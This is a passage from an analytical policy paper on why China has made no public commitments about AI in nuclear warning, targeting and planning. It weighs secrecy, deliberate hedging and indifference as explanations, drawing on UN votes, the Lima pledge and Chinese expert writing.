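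The complaint has some merit. The opportunities the resolution mentions are mainly in disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a state has dismantled its weapons. It does not mention that AI might make missile warnings clearer or give leaders more time, which are the benefits a nuclear-armed state would most want to remain free to pursue.

But the complaint does not explain why the three Western nuclear powers voted against the text, since other states with similar concerns did not. Australia told the committee that the text needed more balance and a fuller account of the opportunities, but voted for it. Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and also voted for it. Japan raised the balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained.

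Other features of the resolution probably mattered more, though the three governments did not cite them. Their own pledge lets them decide which actions are critical, while the Assembly's version would apply to whole systems. The resolution also included a request to publish how the controls work and put the subject on the following year's agenda. A government can accept a promise it wrote itself but resist when other states demand it, particularly states that want nuclear weapons abolished. In the same explanation, the three governments objected to several other nuclear resolutions, including four that referred to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

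The United States had also become more hostile to UN texts on military AI in general. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against a general resolution in the committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States opposed its successor too. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, singled out American and Russian opposition to both that text and the nuclear one. Britain and France did not oppose the general resolution, so this wider shift doesn't explain their objection to the nuclear text.

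The explanation of vote also helps show that the wider American pledge remained policy well after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. General Cotton had used the same phrase about informing and executing decisions in his Senate testimony that March. In October, France read out the three-power commitment with the Trump administration's agreement. Three days later, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate referred the committee to that joint statement for more detail on the US position. The refusal to sign in A Coruña did not withdraw the pledge, but the pledge is a statement of policy, which a later administration could reword or drop.

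The votes are therefore weak evidence of how far each state is prepared to go in controlling AI. The three governments with the most detailed public commitment to human control opposed Resolution 80/23, so opposing it does not show indifference to human control. China's abstention is not evidence that it rejects human control over warning or planning. The governments can be compared by the wording each has adopted as its own, and by that measure China has offered less than the other three.

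### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia gave the fullest case for voting no. Its delegate argued on 30 October that separating nuclear uses of AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion because of its sensitivity. He also called the initiative premature, saying that states had not agreed on what AI is or what human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

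The point about definitions is sound and applies to all three formulas, but it is less convincing as a reason to promise nothing. China and the United States used "human control" at Lima without defining it, and the sentence still rules out some arrangements, such as a computer that launches missiles without a human decision. Russia did not offer a narrower sentence when it explained its vote. Israel and North Korea also voted no in the Assembly, and neither appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on the draft.

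India and Pakistan took positions closer to China's. India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment roughly as broad as the Lima pledge. It abstained because it thought AI in NC3 was complex and needed more discussion, and because it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. It added that AI could have positive effects "in enhancing NC3". India, like China, has a no-first-use policy, so a state with that policy can evidently discuss AI in its nuclear command publicly without revealing how the system works.

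Pakistan agreed that only humans should decide on nuclear use, but its delegate criticised the resolution in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). He thought it was too narrow because the danger was not limited to NC3. He said growing reliance on AI-enabled decision-support tools and autonomous systems could also lead to escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. He also thought the resolution asked for too much openness, because nuclear-armed states differ in how they share sensitive information about their command systems.

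Pakistan abstained on the resolution as a whole, but it voted for the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. It also voted for the preamble's paragraph warning that malfunctions, intrusions, automation bias and hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) could lead to accidental nuclear use. Pakistan was thus willing to endorse a specific description of the risks without accepting a rule about them.

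### How unusual China's silence is

On pledges alone, China is in the middle of the group. In the 2025 debate, only the United States, Britain and France made commitments about the actions that inform a nuclear decision. India and Pakistan spoke of human decisions on nuclear use, which is about as far as China had gone at Lima. Russia explained its opposition but made no pledge. China's head of state made the Lima commitment jointly with the leader of its main nuclear rival, which gives it more political weight than a delegate's remark in a committee.

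China's position stands out more among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because all but China and Russia have made the wider pledge. The difference with the United States makes it harder to treat Lima as an agreement between equals. Both governments affirmed the same sentence there, but it restated only part of what the United States had already promised and has since repeated. That sentence remains the most specific thing China's government has said.

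India has said that AI might improve nuclear command, and Pakistan has named decision-support tools as a possible cause of escalation. China has taken no position in its main policy documents on whether AI belongs in its own nuclear warning or planning. It discusses military AI often and at length, so a general reluctance to talk about the subject can't explain the omission.

The practical value of the Western pledge is harder to establish. The three governments have not published a list of the actions they consider critical, and they voted against a resolution that urged nuclear-weapon states to explain how they put human control into practice. Still, outsiders can use the pledge's wording to hold them to account. A senator can ask an American commander whether a program that ranks strike options is critical to informing the president, and who reviews what it leaves out. A Chinese official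 asked the same question could answer that the Lima statement concerns only the final decision.

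## Secrecy as the explanation

China discloses very little about how it would detect a nuclear attack, choose targets or send orders to its missile crews, and it was secretive about these things long before anyone proposed using AI for them. According to the secrecy explanation, China's silence about AI is part of this longstanding secrecy about nuclear command and is not evidence of its views on AI.

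### What a small force has to hide

The argument starts from the weakness of a small arsenal. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argued that China relies on "first strike uncertainty". China cannot guarantee that its missiles would survive a surprise attack, so it tries to ensure that no attacker can be confident of destroying them all. That doubt has to be large enough to deter, and Wu notes that in 1969 it did not stop the Soviet Union from making nuclear threats against China. In his account, Washington and Moscow only began to believe China had some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after China deployed the DF-3 intermediate-range missile.

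Suppose an attacker has found all 20 of a country's missiles and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, which a reckless leader might accept. If the country has two more missiles that the attacker hasn't found, the chance of destroying them all falls to zero. Even a suspicion that they exist might deter the attack, so the country has good reason to keep the number of its missiles secret.

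Hidden missiles are useless, though, if the order to fire them never arrives. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force, which Cunningham drew on, describes links by radio, cable, optical fibre and satellite, with officers carrying orders by hand if the links fail. An enemy who knew the routes could try to cut them. Using AI would give China more to keep secret. For example, an enemy who knew what data a warning model relied on could try to feed it false signals, and one who knew how software assigned hiding places to mobile launchers could work out where to look for them.

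In a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research body, Wu explained why secrecy matters more to China than to its rivals. The United States and Russia have such large arsenals that they could give each other the coordinates of their missile bases. Britain and France have small ones, but each keeps at least one quiet submarine at sea, so publishing the number of its missiles does not endanger them. When Wu wrote, China had a small arsenal, usually kept its land-based missiles off alert and could not build quiet submarines. He concluded that China had to hide both the number and the location of its weapons.

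Wu also blames inertia. During its tense early decades, the People's Republic classified everything to do with the military as a state secret, and it never developed proper procedures for declassifying this information. The address of the missile force's headquarters was still secret when he wrote, even though two American defence secretaries had visited. If habit is the cause, officials in Beijing may have treated the whole subject as closed without ever weighing the risks of a statement about AI in missile warning.

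China's objection to uniform transparency rules, which it raised at the UN in October 2025, goes back to 1991. That year, its diplomats told the UN Disarmament Commission that openness must be voluntary and must not compromise individual states' security. The Chinese delegation (2026) repeated the objection in May 2026 at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. China also ranks openness about intentions above openness about capabilities. In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office described the no-first-use policy as "the most practical measure of transparency".

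Chinese military texts add little. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, written at the PLA's National Defense University, is a "capstone document" on current strategy, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation series, *In Their Own Words*. The book covers nuclear posture and deterrence, but Saalman found few concrete details in it about NC3. The 2004 textbook is more informative, but Wu writes that the PLA circulated it internally as a confidential document before copies reached foreign university libraries.

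### Disclosure with and without AI

If general secrecy explains the silence, China should say about as little about ordinary radars, target lists and alert levels as it does about AI. The best document for testing this is *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a national report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, published in April 2026. It was the first such report since 2021, according to Amber Wang in the South China Morning Post.

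In the report, China wrote that its nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. When the country is under a nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission orders a higher alert and the forces prepare to strike back. China also listed its promises not to target other nuclear powers. It repeated the Lima statement on AI, including the sentence about "prudent and responsible" development that Xinhua had left out, so China evidently accepts that sentence. But it added nothing about AI in warning, targeting or planning.

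The description of alert levels has a precedent in China's 2008 defence white paper. According to Kristensen's *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, China had never before described how its forces would move from peacetime to crisis to retaliation. China wrote that it aimed its missiles at no country in peacetime, and that after a nuclear attack its missile force would strike back alone or with the other services.

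The table compares such statements with what China has disclosed about AI for the same tasks. It leaves out general statements about "relevant weapon systems" or AI as a whole.

| Function | Disclosed without reference to AI | Disclosed about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | China is improving its strategic early warning | Nothing specific |
| Targeting | China aims its missiles at no country in peacetime | Nothing specific |
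| Planning and options | China would use nuclear weapons only to retaliate, with one service or several | Nothing specific |
| Alert and force management | Forces keep a moderate alert until the Central Military Commission raises it; safety rules govern storage, transport and training | Nothing specific |
| Launch decision | Units act only on the Commission's orders | Humans must control the decision |

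None of the statements in either column names a sensor, gives a threshold for declaring an attack or explains who checks a warning. China has published at least a sentence of principle or general practice about every function in the table, but it has done this for AI only on the launch decision. General secrecy therefore explains the missing technical detail well, but it explains the missing principles on AI less well.

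Time may partly explain the difference. China first described its stages of alert publicly 44 years after its first nuclear test. By that standard, it is early to expect a public statement about warning software, though China made one about AI and the launch decision fairly quickly.

The subject is not taboo in China either. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward* reports that Chinese experts have identified opportunities to use AI in NC3. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Apparently Chinese writers may discuss the idea as long as they don't describe a Chinese system, and some of the discussion is about other countries. Asano's *China's Nuclear Strategy (3)* (2024) found that the little publicly available Chinese research showed a very strong interest in American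 nuclear forces and their command systems. So the silence is the government's, and it covers what China itself does or would refuse to do.

### Principles and the questions they invite

The main objection to the secrecy explanation is that a government can state a principle without revealing how its systems work. Britain and France have promised human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision without naming any radar or program. Having submarines safely at sea may make disclosure less risky for them, but that mainly explains why they can publish the number of their missiles. A promise that a person will check any warning produced by AI would not help an enemy find a British submarine or a Chinese launcher.

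Wu's own account of which disclosures are dangerous supports the objection. The disclosures he considers harmful include the exact number of weapons, their locations, their precise range and accuracy, and the details of their guidance. He thinks China can safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, and that announcing test flights or the names of missiles under development may even strengthen deterrence. A pledge about who reviews a warning is much closer to the disclosures he considers safe, since nobody could use it to plan a disarming strike. It would also be a statement of intentions, which China says is the most important kind of openness.

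China has already made such promises about targeting. Besides the 1998 declaration with the United States, it agreed with Russia in 1994 that neither would target the other with strategic nuclear weapons. In 2000, the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they targeted no country. Outsiders have no practical way to check where a missile is aimed, and China made these promises without opening its targeting system to anyone.

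A better reply is that a pledge would invite questions. If China promised human control over AI in missile warning, foreign diplomats would ask whether it used AI there, at which step, and who could overrule the software. Answering would reveal part of the system, refusing would look evasive, and answering only some questions would hint at which parts were sensitive. The sponsors of Resolution 80/23 had already asked nuclear-armed states for policies that put human control into practice, not just a promise.

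Some Chinese scholars see such requests as a trap. Wu reports that Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng describe a "dilemma of transparency", in which one country demands openness, its rival becomes suspicious and refuses, and the first country uses the refusal to discredit the rival. In their view, the United States gains most when China refuses.

The response to China's 2008 white paper gives the worry about further questions some basis. Kristensen welcomed the new openness but wondered whether China's solid-fuel missiles carried warheads in peacetime, and why the text gave submarines a role in "strategic deterrence" in one passage but only "some nuclear counterattack capabilities" in another. He also doubted that no first use would hold if an invader threatened the survival of the state. In 2025, China's single line on early warning and rapid response drew similar scrutiny. The Arms Control Association's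 *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* compared the line with American intelligence claims about a more responsive Chinese force and concluded that it fell short of confirming them.

Still, China could decline to answer the questions. It has left many such questions open and kept publishing short statements about its forces. Britain and France have not listed the actions they consider critical, and there is little sign that this has hurt them. The prospect of awkward questions could explain why Chinese officials are reluctant to make a wider pledge, but it doesn't show that such a pledge would endanger China's missiles.

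Silence also has drawbacks for China. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), uncertainty about China's growing arsenal has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned no first use. The paper treats these predictions as possible but not necessarily the most likely. A Chinese official might accept that drawback, since deterrence in Wu's sense depends on an adversary's uncertainty. But that uncertainty has to be about whether the adversary could destroy China's missiles, and hiding whether a person checks China's warning data does not add to it.

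### A larger arsenal

Wu put China's arsenal at no more than 300 weapons in 2016. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads by early 2025 and ranked the expansion among the largest and fastest of any nuclear-armed state. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, open-source analysts discovered a large-scale build-up in 2021, and China's white paper neither acknowledged it nor explained the thinking behind it. Wu had called it irresponsible to infer a massive hidden programme from China's lack of transparency. He may have been right at the time, but the later build-up shows that China can make large changes to its forces without announcing them.

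As China's arsenal grows, it has less reason to hide the arsenal's size. If the country in the earlier example had 200 missiles instead of 20, and the attacker had found every one, the chance of destroying them all would be less than one in 20,000, and about ten would probably survive. Wu cites a forecast by Li Bin, another Chinese nuclear expert, that as China's forces became harder to destroy, their safety would depend on hiding their locations rather than their number, and that China would become more open as a result. To some extent it has. At a parade in September 2025, it showed its land, sea and air nuclear forces as a triad for the first time.

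Chinese scholars have also long argued that strong countries should be more transparent than weak ones. This principle becomes more awkward for China as its own forces grow. China responded in its April 2026 report that its nuclear force is "nowhere near" those of the United States or Russia.

But more missiles do much less to protect the command network. The calculation above assumes that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. A cut communications link or a deceived warning centre could disable many of them at once, whether there were 20 or 200. In the same report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, seeks "left-of-launch defeat" of missiles, which means stopping them before they take off. A government that fears this has reason to conceal its warning and command systems however many warheads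 it has. It would have even more reason if it came to rely on early warning to launch before enemy missiles landed.

China's past openness is harder to reconcile with the argument from vulnerability. In the 1980s and 1990s, when its arsenal was much smaller, China let American visitors into almost all of its nuclear weapons research facilities and test sites, knowing that some were intelligence officers. Cunningham writes that in the 1990s Chinese scientists even asked the United States for help with technical controls against unauthorised use of the weapons, and that the Americans gave none. That request directly concerned command and control, although it came from weapons scientists and not from the units that would fire the missiles.

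Wu attributes the openness to a relatively high degree of mutual trust, which collapsed after a 1999 American congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. If he is right, China's secrecy depends on its relations with Washington as well as on the weakness of its forces. Those relations now give little reason to expect more openness. In April 2026 China's arms control chief rejected an American proposal for multilateral nuclear talks as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026).

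### Why speak about the launch decision?

A government determined to say nothing about AI in NC3 would not have made the Lima statement. Secrecy could still be the explanation if China's aim is to avoid questions rather than to keep completely silent. The statement covers the part of the process where China has least to hide. Foreign governments already knew that the Central Military Commission controls the weapons, and a promise that people will make the final decision doesn't draw attention to any particular sensor or program, the way a promise about warning or targeting would.

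But if China were worried only about its secrets, the launch pledge should have been easy to make, because it gives away nothing technical. By the American account, China refused to make it in the summer of 2024. China may have been saving the pledge as a concession for a meeting between presidents, or it may have disliked accepting a text on American terms. Neither motive has much to do with protecting a retaliatory force. The pledge China finally made covers only the launch decision, which would also have suited a government that wanted to remain free to use AI in everything before that decision.

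## A deliberate hedge as the explanation

On this explanation, China left pre-launch functions out of its Lima pledge on purpose, to stay free to adopt software it might later want for detecting an attack sooner, recognising targets in satellite pictures or drafting strike plans. It would have given up only the option of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, which it did not want.

China plausibly did not want machines to have launch authority. A computer that could order a launch would weaken the Central Military Commission's control of the weapons, so Xi gave up little by promising that humans would decide. The claim that China wants to keep the option of using AI in warning, targeting and planning needs more support, and the published case for it is weaker than it first appears.

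### The analysts' case

Yuan (2026) states this view most plainly in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Yuan describes China's positions on military AI, including AI in NC3, as ambivalent, and reports that analysts think Beijing wants "maximum flexibility" to pursue military AI and compete with the United States.

Yuan is passing on other people's opinion. One of the two articles he cites is Woojoo Hong's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024). Hong attributes the idea to "some observers", who suspect that China declined the Seoul text so that it could put AI into its forces as quickly as possible. Hong adds that American export controls have limited China's ability to make the advanced chips that military AI needs, which makes Beijing wary of endorsing rules that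 might slow it down further. That is plausible, but the argument is about military AI in general and would apply equally to drones and logistics software.

In an October 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani ask whether Chinese and American silence about AI in NC3 reflects a lack of attention or deliberate ambiguity to preserve an advantage. They don't choose between the two, but they expect China to stick to positions that don't restrict its military modernisation or the growth of its arsenal.

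Saalman finds China's posture "subject to ambiguity and change", pointing to the country's rapid progress in AI and nuclear forces and its return to the older formula. A government would probably have a posture like this whether it was keeping its options open or had not made up its mind. Saalman does not say that the ambiguity is deliberate.

The order of the American requests is better evidence of design. Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, American officials hoped to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control altogether, or at least to set up formal talks about it, but they got neither, according to press reports discussed in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. By the summer of 2024, Chhabra was speaking publicly about keeping autonomous systems away from the decision to launch, and the Lima sentence covers only that decision. China therefore accepted a narrow promise a year after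 it had held back from a broader one, as a hedging government would.

However, the drafts are not public, and American officials may have narrowed the request for their own reasons. They had already learned that the wider wording discouraged other countries. In February 2023, the United States included the phrase about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions in a draft declaration on military AI. It removed the phrase that November because, a State Department official explained, it did not want the sentence to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the declaration.

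### From exposed launchers to faster warning

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons suggests why China might want this freedom. Much of it concerns the survival of China's missiles, especially the mobile ones, which depend on hiding. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University that Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote that AI's reconnaissance abilities had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. In their view, AI could upset deterrence by making a country's retaliation less credible, even without eliminating its ability to retaliate.

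Yuan finds the same fear in more recent Chinese work. American surveillance aided by AI might locate launch sites on land and at sea, exposing them to precise long-range strikes with conventional or nuclear weapons. AI might also improve defences against any missiles that survived.

These two effects compound. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles, an attacker can destroy 60 of them, and missile defences stop a quarter of the rest, so 30 get through. If AI lets the attacker destroy 85 and stop half of the rest, only seven or eight get through.

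Conventional strikes pose a particular problem for China because its no-first-use policy appears to rule out a nuclear response to them. Alex Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, cites a 2021 warning in the PLA's official newspaper that drone swarms could penetrate air defences and launch pre-emptive strikes on China's ability to retaliate. Possible targets include missile launchers, command networks and early-warning systems.

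Some Chinese experts are less worried. Richter cites some who argued in 2020 that drones with conventional explosives would do little damage to hardened silos and would have difficulty finding launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. Yuan reports that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear-armed states can preserve stability by hardening, hiding and duplicating their forces. But the sceptical articles are based on the drones and software of their time, and a military planner has to consider the equipment an adversary may have in 2035.

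A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground can plan to fire them before enemy missiles arrive. In the example, launching on warning would get all 100 missiles into the air, and 50 would pass the improved defences. The US Department of Defense assesses that China is building satellites and radars that would give it this option. Richter argues that moving towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI, because leaders would have very little time and the sensors would produce a lot of data. Chinese authors suggest that AI could screen this data, separate real warnings from false ones and propose responses to commanders, and the Lima statement doesn't restrict any of these uses.

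However, launching on warning is hard to reconcile with no first use. China would need to know that the incoming missiles were nuclear, and a radar track does not show what a warhead contains. Software might estimate the odds that they were, based on the launch site, missile type and size of the attack. China's leaders would then be relying partly on that estimate to tell whether they were retaliating or striking first.

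China may also want to use AI to find other countries' weapons. Richter reports that Chinese analysts have considered using cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that American missile submarines use, and then follow the submarines. Other Chinese experts doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones to cover the area. A broad promise about AI in nuclear targeting might restrict such work before China knew whether it was feasible.

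Chinese experts also conclude, according to Yuan, that trust in AI for these roles remains relatively low and that human intervention is central. They worry about errors nobody can explain, corrupted data and escalation caused by decisions made too fast. One Chinese observer cited by Richter points to the shortage of good training data. No country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so a warning model would have to learn from tests, exercises and simulations. An enemy who understood how the model weighed its evidence could also mislead it by exposing some launchers and hiding others.

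This uncertainty is a reason to avoid commitments. A government that has promised nothing can adopt the software if it improves, and loses nothing by leaving it alone if it disappoints. Taking back a public promise would be more embarrassing. Yuan adds that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI in NC3 assuming their rivals are too, so Chinese officials would have little desire to be the only ones to rule it out.

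### How much freedom a wider pledge would cost

The wider pledge does not rule out AI, which weakens this reasoning. The United States has made that pledge and continued to explore AI for the work it covers. According to The Washington Times (2024), General Cotton told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. He also told them that Strategic Command had no equivalent of the computer that takes over the nuclear arsenal in the film *WarGames*. China could adopt the American wording and still build nearly everything its experts discuss, as long as people took part in the critical steps.

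The hedge explanation is therefore strongest if China might want to take people out of some of those steps, and time pressure could be one reason to do so. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine will land 12 minutes after sensors detect it, and China needs five minutes to send an order and launch, which leaves seven. If officers spend one minute confirming the warning, another checking the assessment and a third reviewing the strike options that software has discarded, the leaders have four minutes to decide. Without those checks they would have all seven, but nobody would have examined the information they were given. A government that expected to rely on launch on warning might want to keep the option of removing the checks. There is no public evidence that China wants to, and the Chinese experts Yuan describes favour more human intervention.

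China might instead worry about how others would later interpret the pledge. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. But the same vagueness would let China interpret the pledge narrowly. A desire for flexibility can explain why China is in no hurry to promise more, but the explanation would be stronger if the pledge limited China's options more.

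### Holding the pledge back for a price

In the bargaining version of the argument, China may have no particular use for the freedom it has kept. It withholds a wider pledge because the United States wants one and might make concessions to get it. Unlike a government that is hedging, one that is bargaining should at some point say what it wants in return.

Lawfare comes closest to making a case for this version in its explanation of why China held back in 2023. The United States had already promised human control unilaterally, so a joint promise with China would have required no new US concession. The article also suggests "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Both might explain China's caution, but reactive devaluation is hardly a bargaining strategy, because it could lead a government to refuse a good deal.

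A no-first-use agreement is the concession China would most obviously want. Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported on the American request in May 2024 and noted that in February China had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty first. The article does not report that China had made such a treaty a condition for the AI declaration.

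China again asked for a mutual no-first-use treaty in May 2026, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026), which does not mention AI. A month earlier, the ministry had listed separate working papers on no first use and on reducing nuclear risks for the same conference. China has made no known public offer of a wider AI pledge in return for no first use or anything else.

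The lack of such a statement counts against the bargaining version, because China openly states its conditions elsewhere in nuclear diplomacy. In the May 2026 statement, it called on the states with the largest arsenals to make further cuts, "thereby creating conditions" for other nuclear-weapon states to join the disarmament process. Its diplomats could easily have attached a similar condition to an AI pledge.

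China might also want access to computer chips in return for ending its silence. The Washington Times reported that Chinese officials had protested against American chip restrictions instead of engaging on AI in strategic weapons. The United States could relax an export rule far more easily than it could change its nuclear doctrine, so this would be a more realistic trade. But protesting against the restrictions does not amount to offering a trade. The newspaper also reported that Chinese officials said even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence, which sounds more like secrecy than bargaining.

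Yuan writes that Beijing has promoted agreements to prohibit the use of AI-enabled weapons against other countries' strategic assets. Such a rule would address China's fears more directly, because China's mobile missiles would be safer if the United States accepted it and kept to it. But the document Yuan cites is China's position paper of December 2021, which predates the American attempts to get a nuclear AI pledge from Xi, so China cannot have written it as a counter-offer.

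China also made the Lima pledge without any visible American concession in return. It may have received something in private, or it may have valued a friendly final meeting with Biden. But on the public evidence, the bargaining version is little more than a reasonable guess about how diplomats behave.

### Votes, forums and American flexibility

China's abstention on Resolution 80/23 is compatible with a hedge, but it fits several other motives equally well. Because the resolution is non-binding, abstaining left China just as free as voting no would have, as six other nuclear-armed states did. It also spared China from voting against Xi's own words. RSIS (2026) describes the resolution as a key platform for further dialogue on the human role in NC3, and an abstaining state can join that dialogue without having rejected its premise.

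The refusals to sign REAIM texts are also ambiguous, because China has other reasons to dislike the forum. Saalman describes the summits as Western-driven, even when South Korea is a host. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. China also has less reason to accept other countries' rules at REAIM because it is already shaping rules elsewhere. At the ministerial meeting in Seoul, it pointed out that it had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Two months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

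It is unclear how firm this objection is, because Hong writes that China signed the call to action at the first REAIM summit in 2023 and Saalman writes that it did not. If Hong is right, China was willing to accept a sufficiently general text from a Western-led forum, which would suggest that it disliked something in the more detailed Seoul text.

China abstained at the UN on a text that Mexico led and the three Western nuclear powers opposed, so dislike of Western forums cannot explain the abstention. This is some evidence that Beijing objects to the content of wider commitments, although it may have objected to the request for published doctrine rather than to human control over warning and planning.

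The United States wants flexibility too. Klare reports that when the American delegation opposed the UN's general resolution on military AI, it warned against a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". Mennesson and Harjani found that neither country's 2025 AI plan addressed the use of AI in NC3, and Saalman thinks that American policy may be changing as well. Washington has kept much of its freedom of action while making the wider promise, and Beijing could probably do the same. The desire for that freedom does little to explain why the two governments' pledges differ.

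Even if China is hedging, that does not mean it plans to use the option it is keeping open. In August 2024 The Washington Times reported concerns that China's refusal to accept limits might mean it was considering an automated system that could retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. Russia's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a Cold War system of this kind. Xi's promise at Lima three months later is hard to reconcile with such a plan. Treating the silence on warning and targeting as proof of a programme could be a similar mistake. Richter warns that Chinese expert writing has limited predictive power because the government reveals little about its nuclear concepts or its plans for AI.

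For the silence to be a deliberate hedge, officials in Beijing must also have considered AI in warning, targeting and planning and chosen to leave those functions out. They very likely thought carefully about the launch decision, given the months of American pressure before Lima. There is much less evidence that they thought as carefully about the functions that come before it.

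## Indifference as the explanation

Officials in Beijing may never have settled on a view of AI in nuclear warning, targeting and planning, because nobody with authority thought the matter pressing. In that case, China's silence would reflect neither a secret policy nor a plan to keep options open.

This has several possible explanations, which could all be true at once. Chinese leaders may think the uses of AI in nuclear forces are too limited to need rules, or that a state that plans only to retaliate has little need for the speed AI offers. The officials who write China's arms-control texts may also be thinking of autonomous conventional weapons when they write about military AI.

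### Too limited to need a policy

Many Chinese experts expect AI to matter more for conventional war than for nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translated passages from dozens of Chinese articles and found this view alongside more pessimistic ones. Jia and Wang (2020) argue for it in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Forms of War*. They describe AI as a tool for processing data according to clear rules, and say it would make individual weapons more capable, let forces fight as decentralised networks that are harder to destroy, and speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They conclude that this would strengthen conventional deterrence but not affect stability based on nuclear deterrence.

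Su and Yuan translate passages that give the nuclear side of the reasoning. AI could in theory improve surveillance of another country's nuclear weapons, but this is harder in practice than it sounds. Better surveillance would still not fundamentally change whether a great power's weapons survived an attack, and AI would do little to stop the surviving weapons from getting through missile defences. The attacked country could still retaliate, so no great power would have a motive to strike first.

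This reasoning only concerns whether missiles survive and reach their targets, but an official who accepted it might well conclude that nuclear AI needed no policy of its own. Even with every missile safe in its tunnel, AI could misclassify a satellite launch as an attack, or drop the option of waiting from the list that leaders see.

Chinese experts' low trust in AI for NC3 could also make a policy seem unnecessary. One article in Su and Yuan's collection complains that the models for assessing threats and allocating targets have not been tested against real combat data. CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), a short notice from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, reports a general view among scientists that AI was still "weak", meaning it could only do a particular task. Low trust is a reason not to deploy a system, and perhaps not to bother with rules for it,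 but it is also a common reason for wanting rules.

Better evidence for indifference comes from what Chinese experts consider safe. Su and Yuan find general agreement among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should stay in an auxiliary role at the strategic level, with people making the final decision. On that view, nearly everything before the launch decision is auxiliary work suitable for AI, including the work of the software that filtered the 40 strike options. A Chinese official who held this view would probably consider the Lima pledge complete, even though it doesn't cover such software.

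Most of this evidence is several years old, and AI has improved enormously since. In his 2026 policy brief, Yuan still describes nuclear uses of AI as "tentative and limited", but the brief repeats the 2023 survey almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that Chinese opinion has stayed the same.

### Less need for speed

No first use could also make AI look less urgent. Suppose a country expects 30 of its missiles to survive any attack. Those 30 will do much the same damage whether it fires them ten minutes or ten hours after the attack. Its leaders can wait for proof that nuclear weapons have exploded on their territory, so software that cuts the analysis of a radar track from three minutes to one gains them little. China's practice of storing warheads away from missiles, which Cunningham described in 2019, is consistent with a plan that doesn't depend on retaliating quickly.

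Chinese experts make part of this argument. They are generally confident that enough weapons would survive an attack, and Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng suggested in their 2018 Tsinghua report that hardened silos could offset some of the instability AI causes. One article that Su and Yuan translate treats no first use as a remedy and urges nuclear-weapon states to affirm it while they develop AI for deterrence. The conclusion that a force able to survive an attack has less need for speed is an inference from these views.

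Official policy is evidence against indifference. China listed "rapid response" among its aims for its nuclear forces in a 2015 defence white paper, as Su and Yuan note, and did so again in November 2025. Su and Yuan argue that China's small arsenal makes AI in nuclear command critical, because China has to be sure it can retaliate and AI shortens the time needed to analyse data and decide. If China is also moving towards launch on warning, as the US Department of Defense believes, its leaders would have only minutes to decide.

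A country that launches only after being hit still has to plan. After an attack, it must find out which launchers still work, which links still carry orders and which targets still matter, and AI could help with all three. If only 30 of 100 missiles survive, many of the old strike plans no longer work, and staff have to draft new ones from incomplete information. No first use also makes a false report of a nuclear explosion more dangerous, because the report would appear to meet China's condition for using its own weapons. A retaliatory policy might explain why Beijing gives little thought to faster warning, but it doesn't explain why Beijing would have no view on AI in planning or in confirming an attack.

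### Diplomats and officers

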